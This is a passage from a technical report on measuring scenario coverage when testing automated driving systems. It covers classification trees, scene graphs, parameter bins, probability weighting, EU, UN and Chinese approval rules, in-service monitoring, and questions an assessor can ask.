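One way to build the list is to start from the ODD. The European Commission's 2022 text on fully automated vehicles describes how to do this by listing every kind of object that can appear in the ODD, what each can do, and how the ADS should respond. Its example has ten events for other vehicles, including an oncoming vehicle that encroaches on the lane, so an engineer who followed it would find the wrong-way driver. The example also includes pedestrians, cyclists, animals and shopping carts. However, it lists debris only as lying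 still in the lane, so a ladder sliding off the lorry ahead would need a separate entry.

Engineers can check such a list against recorded traffic. They label every encounter in the recordings and count those that fit no scenario. If they find none in 1,000 hours, the true rate could still be as high as one every 333 hours, by the rule of three. At that rate, a fleet of 1,000 vehicles each driving ten hours a day would meet about 30 unlisted encounters a day.

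Labelling by hand is slow, so *SCOUT* (Yildiz, Thornton and colleagues, 2025) trains a program to do it, using a list of 95 types of conflict from SHRP2, the American study of everyday driving. People first label a small set of clips. A large model that processes images and text learns from these and labels many more, and a small model that needs less computation learns to reproduce the large model's labels. Yildiz and colleagues acknowledge that the quality of those labels limits how well the small model performs.

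Errors matter most for rare conflicts. If the program wrongly reports a head-on conflict in one clip out of 1,000, then 100,000 clips produce about 100 false reports, and the type appears covered even if it never occurred. Somebody has to watch the clips assigned to each rare type. A list of conflict types based on human driving may also omit conflicts that an ADS causes, for example by stopping where no human driver would.

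### Trees and graphs

A count of every combination of features includes many that make no sense. Suppose the road is either a junction, where the vehicle can go left, right or straight on, or a multi-lane road, where it may or may not change lanes. Treating road type, direction and lane change as independent features gives 2 × 3 × 2 = 12 combinations. A tree that puts directions only under junctions and lane changes only under multi-lane roads gives 3 + 2 = 5.

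Schallau, Naujokat and colleagues (2023), in *Tree-Based Scenario Classification*, define coverage as the number of scenario classes observed divided by the number the classification tree allows. They recorded 100 five-minute simulations of city traffic in CARLA and split them into 113,767 segments. Coverage for the same recordings differed greatly depending on which features the tree contained.

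| Features in the tree | Classes covered |
|---|---|
| Roads, lanes and signs | 100% |
| Weather, time of day and traffic density | 97% |
| Behaviour of other road users | 72% |
| Roads and other road users together | 48% |
| All features | 26% |

The full tree allows about 5,000 classes, of which 3,702 never occurred. A manufacturer that tested every class that did occur could truthfully report either 100 per cent coverage of those classes or 26 per cent coverage of the full tree. Some of the missing classes may be impossible, since the tree gives only an upper limit on what can happen, so even a perfect test programme might not cover 100 per cent of the tree.

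To explain the gaps, Schallau and colleagues looked for pairs of features that never occurred together. One such pair was heavy traffic and a yield sign. The three maps had only one junction with a yield sign, and it was on a small side road. Knowing which pairs are missing is more useful than knowing the overall percentage, because the tester can fill the gap by adding a map.

The team's 1,104 hours of driving come from just over eight hours of simulated traffic, viewed from each vehicle in turn. The total therefore overstates how much distinct traffic the data contains, because one traffic jam appears many times.

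A tree with these features shows little about how demanding an encounter was. The feature "pedestrian crossed" applies whenever a pedestrian is in the ego vehicle's lane and no more than 10 m ahead. It applies whether the vehicle is crawling or travelling at 50 km/h, so one easy encounter is enough to cover the class.

Graphs describe how road users are arranged. In *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving*, Mühlenstädt and Bause (2026) represent each road user as a point and draw links between those that follow each other, travel in neighbouring lanes or drive in opposite directions. A program then searches each scene for 18 patterns they defined by hand, such as a cut-in or a line of vehicles at a junction. The method works for any number of road users, but only 62 per cent of road users belonged to one of the patterns.

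The comparison between real and simulated traffic is more informative. A cut-out at a junction, in which the vehicle ahead leaves the lane and exposes another one, appeared in 8.2 per cent of 17,000 scenes from American cities but in only 0.3 per cent of 2,050 CARLA scenes, or about six. Some patterns also had different speeds in the two sets. In one common pattern, CARLA had too few vehicles in the next lane travelling at 43–54 km/h. Six cut-outs are too few to vary the speeds and gaps, although a test set can reveal faults without realistic proportions.

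Mühlenstädt and Bause also trained a neural network to place similar scenes close together, so that real scenes with no simulated neighbour stand out. This avoids defining patterns by hand, but which scenes count as similar then depends on the training. They randomly deleted about a tenth of the links and taught the network to treat the result as the same scene. The network may therefore place two scenes close together even though one car is directly ahead of another in only one of them, and that difference can determine whether the ego vehicle has to brake.

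### Bins and combinations of bins

Within one logical scenario, a tester can divide each parameter's range into bins and count a bin as covered once a run falls into it. Five parameters with eight bins each give 40 bins but 8⁵ = 32,768 combinations. Eight runs can cover all 40 bins if each run uses a new bin for every parameter, but 1,000 runs can cover at most 1,000 combinations, or about 3 per cent. The table shows what 1,000 runs drawn uniformly at random would cover on average.

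| What the tester counts | Total number | Covered by 1,000 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Single bins | 40 | 100% |
| Pairs of bins | 640 | Practically 100% |
| Triples of bins | 5,120 | 86% |
| Combinations of four bins | 20,480 | 22% |
| Combinations of all five | 32,768 | 3% |

In simulation, testers can often avoid low coverage of the full combinations. With 1,000 simulators and 30-second runs, running each of the 32,768 combinations once takes about 17 minutes.

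Chandra Shekar and Arab report 100 per cent coverage of the parameter space for the tests described earlier, because their index averages the share of bins used for each parameter and ignores how the bins were combined. Yet the 1,024 runs reached at most 6.8 per cent of the 15,120 combinations of bins. Half the runs tested encounters between vehicles, where pedestrian or cyclist speed does not apply, so the true figure may be closer to 3.4 per cent. A run took 20–25 seconds, so one computer could have covered every combination in about four days.

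They also report that the runs included 87 per cent of the critical combinations, such as a high speed with a short time to collision. This is a better measure, but they don't say how many critical combinations there are. If each is a combination of all five parameters, there can be no more than 1,177, because 1,024 runs could not cover 87 per cent of a larger number. At least 92 per cent of the space would then count as uncritical, and an assessor would want to know why.

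Measured coverage depends on the width of the bins, just as verified volume depends on the size of the boxes used to measure it. With four bins per parameter instead of eight, there are 1,024 combinations, and 1,000 runs that each fall in a different combination cover 98 per cent of them.

Testers should assign each run to a bin by what happened in it, not by what they planned. Apollo's cut-in was planned for 7 m but happened at 36 m. Assigning that run by the plan would have filled one of the most dangerous bins with a harmless run.

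### Weighting combinations by probability

The measures described so far give a rare encounter the same weight as an everyday one. Probability-weighted coverage instead adds up the probabilities of the combinations the tests reached.

The share of classes a test set covers can differ greatly from the share of driving it covers. When Schallau and colleagues combined roads with other road users, the tree allowed about 365 classes, but 15 of them contained 75 per cent of the segments. A test set with only those 15 would cover 4 per cent of the classes and 75 per cent of the driving.

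The weighted figure can be high even when the tests miss the encounters that matter most. If the tests cover 99 per cent of cut-ins by probability and a vehicle meets 4.7 cut-ins an hour, it meets an uncovered one about every 21 hours. The uncovered cut-ins are likely to include the shortest gaps and the hardest braking, and the probabilities are least reliable for such rare cases. The manufacturer should therefore report the weighted figure with a list of the missing combinations, so that an assessor can identify the dangerous ones.

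### A method for covering every combination

The European aviation regulator requires developers of AI-based systems to show that they have covered the whole ODD, but there is no standard way of doing so. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, propose a procedure:

1. Merge parameters that describe similar conditions, such as the type and intensity of precipitation, if this hides no important difference.
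2. Work out how the remaining parameters depend on one another, from physics where possible and otherwise from data.
3. Remove combinations that are impossible or cannot become dangerous.
4. Divide the parameters into bins, with narrower bins where small changes matter more.
5. List the combinations that no run has reached, run a new scenario for each, and repeat until none is left.

One team measured coverage for a system that advises pilots how to avoid another aircraft. Five variables, including the difference in altitude and both aircraft's climb rates, gave 55,296,000 combinations. Fixing the other aircraft's climb rate and ignoring the previous advice left 192,000, and two physical rules reduced these to 76,416. The team had 1.97 million rows of data from earlier simulations, but these covered only 2,001 of the remaining combinations, or 2.6 per cent.

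One of the physical rules uses the maximum climb rate, which is about 53 ft per second. Ten seconds before the aircraft are closest, the pilot can change the altitude difference by at most 533 ft. A near collision means a separation of less than 100 ft, so the rule removes any altitude difference above 633 ft.

The other rule removes too many encounters, because it excludes every one in which the aircraft are moving apart vertically. For example, an aircraft might be 50 ft below another and descending at 100 ft per minute five seconds before they are closest. At the closest point it would be only 58 ft below, which is a near collision by the paper's threshold. The other aircraft's climb rate is also fixed at zero, so even full coverage would include no encounter in which that aircraft climbs or descends.

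Engineers could make a similar mistake with cut-ins by removing every instance in which the other car is as fast as the ego vehicle and doesn't brake. These instances are harmless if the ego vehicle holds its speed, but a faulty ADS might accelerate. A sample of the excluded combinations is worth running to check that the reasons for excluding them hold.

Stefani and colleagues call coverage "necessary but not sufficient" for safety, because a combination counts as covered once a run reaches it, whatever the outcome. In Chandra Shekar and Arab's tests with 100 per cent coverage, the autopilot collided in 127 of the 1,024 runs, and coverage would still have been 100 per cent if it had collided in all of them.

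An ADS can pass a test despite having a fault. According to a software-testing model cited by Stefani and colleagues, a test reveals a fault only if it runs the faulty code, the fault corrupts the program's state, and the error reaches the output. An ADS that loses track of the other car for half a second during a gentle cut-in may still pass comfortably, but the same fault could cause a collision at a shorter gap.

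### What the EU requires

In EU law, the European Commission's 2022 text requires a minimum set of scenarios, which includes lane changes, turning and crossing, emergency manoeuvres, motorway entries and exits, and toll stations, where these are relevant to the ODD. The manufacturer must also generate scenarios for other reasonably foreseeable critical situations, including failures, and document its method. If the vehicle relies on remote assistance, the scenarios must include problems with that assistance.

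The text distinguishes nominal, critical and failure scenarios. Engineers derive nominal scenarios, such as an ordinary cut-in, by listing objects and events. They derive critical scenarios, such as a close cut-in with low sun shining into the camera, by choosing extreme values or analysing hazards systematically. In a failure scenario, the radar might stop working just before the cut-in.

No minimum coverage percentage applies. An assessor may set coverage thresholds, and the test cases the authority selects must provide "sufficient test coverage" of all scenarios, parameters and environmental influences. The text does not define "sufficient", so two authorities could reach different conclusions from the same evidence.

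Simulation alone is not enough for approval; the authority must also conduct or witness a minimum set of physical tests. For cut-ins, these include a car, a motorcycle and a bicycle where relevant to the ODD; constant speed, acceleration and braking; different sideways speeds; and both avoidable and unavoidable collisions. The text does not specify which of these to combine. With two sideways speeds, three runs could include every item at least once, while testing all the combinations would take 36. At 20 minutes each, the 36 runs would take a day and a half on the track, which seems worthwhile to avoid the weakness of single-bin coverage.

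The manufacturer must satisfy the authority that the ADS controls the vehicle safely in untested conditions. It does this mainly through its safety concept, which explains how the design deals with hazards and what evidence supports it. The authority checks samples of this argument and may inspect confidential analyses at the manufacturer's premises. The manufacturer also needs a safety management system certificate, which is valid for up to three years.

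The manufacturer must compare the automated vehicle's risk with that of manual driving both overall and for each safety-relevant scenario, so a good result in common cut-ins cannot make up for a poor one in scenarios with pedestrians.

The European Commission's 2026 amendment adds a more specific list of 17 basic tests for automated valet parking, from starting a trip to losing the wireless connection. The manufacturer selects the tests relevant to its ODD. One test places an object in up to eight positions, including behind a curve and at the top of a ramp. The authority can demand additional scenarios within the ODD.

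The size of that object is a weak point. The test uses the "smallest relevant object", which the manufacturer specifies and the amendment defines as the smallest vulnerable road user that the system can detect and react to. Under a literal reading, a system that cannot detect a crawling child would be tested with a larger object. But the duty to avoid all collisions still applies, and the 2022 text calls for special attention to children and prams, so an authority has good grounds for insisting on a child-sized object.

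### The UN and Chinese rules

The global rules adopted in June 2026 come in two versions, UN Regulation 185 and Global Technical Regulation 26. Both rely more on a safety case and in-service monitoring than on fixed tests.

In a safety case, a coverage figure supports only one step of the argument. For cut-ins, the manufacturer has to show that its list of scenarios includes every relevant kind of cut-in, that the parameter ranges are wide enough, that the test runs cover those ranges, that the ADS passed, and that the simulator's results match those from the track. If the ranges come only from dry roads, full coverage provides no evidence about wet ones.

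Results from fixed tests are easier to compare between manufacturers, but developers can tune an ADS to pass them, and no single list of tests fits every ODD. A safety case can be specific to the ODD, but each manufacturer chooses its own scenarios and bins, and an authority with few specialists may struggle to challenge those choices. The EU's combination of required tests and a safety concept reduces both problems if the authority varies its tests and doesn't announce the exact values in advance.

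China has its own mandatory national standard, GB 44721:2026 (recommended standards have the prefix GB/T instead of GB). A manufacturer that sells in both Europe and China can reuse its method for measuring coverage but needs to recalculate the results, because the ranges and probabilities depend on local traffic.

### Monitoring vehicles in service

Vehicles on the road encounter situations that the scenario list left out. Under the European Commission's 2022 text, manufacturers must notify the authorities without delay of collisions that cause serious damage or an injury requiring medical assistance. They have one month to report certain other problems, such as a vehicle driving outside its ODD. If they modify the ADS to remove an unreasonable risk, they must describe any scenario they had not anticipated. They must also show in a yearly report that the system's safety in traffic is consistent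 with the assessment made before approval.

Monitoring can improve the scenario list much sooner than it can confirm that vehicles meet a target for deaths. EU rules for small series limit each vehicle type to 1,500 registrations a year, according to the European Commission. If 1,500 vehicles each drive ten hours a day, they drive about 5.5 million hours in a year. Even if no one dies in that time, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 5.5 × 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour, more than five times the Commission's indicative target. But an encounter that is missing from the scenario list and happens once in 10,000 hours would occur about 550 times.

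A manufacturer has to notice a missing scenario before adding it to the list. The ADS must record events such as emergency manoeuvres, detected collisions and failures, but if it never detects a pedestrian and avoids hitting them by luck, it may record none of these. Manufacturers therefore also need complaints from the public and randomly chosen footage of ordinary driving. Each newly discovered scenario should go on the list, which lowers the coverage figure until somebody tests that scenario. A figure that stays at 100 per cent for years may only mean that nobody is adding scenarios.

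### Questions for an assessor

An assessor who receives a coverage figure can put these questions to the manufacturer:

1. How many scenarios or combinations are in the set, and how many did the tests reach? A percentage without both numbers is impossible to check.
2. How did you compile the list of scenarios, and how many recorded encounters fit none of them?
3. Which combinations did you exclude, and what happened when you ran a sample of them?
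4. Why did you choose these bins, and how far does coverage fall if you halve their width?
5. Did you count the values you planned or those that occurred in the runs?
6. How likely are the missing combinations in traffic, and which of them could cause the most harm?
7. How many runs failed, and did you repeat the tests after changing the software?
8. What has monitoring added to the list since the last assessment?
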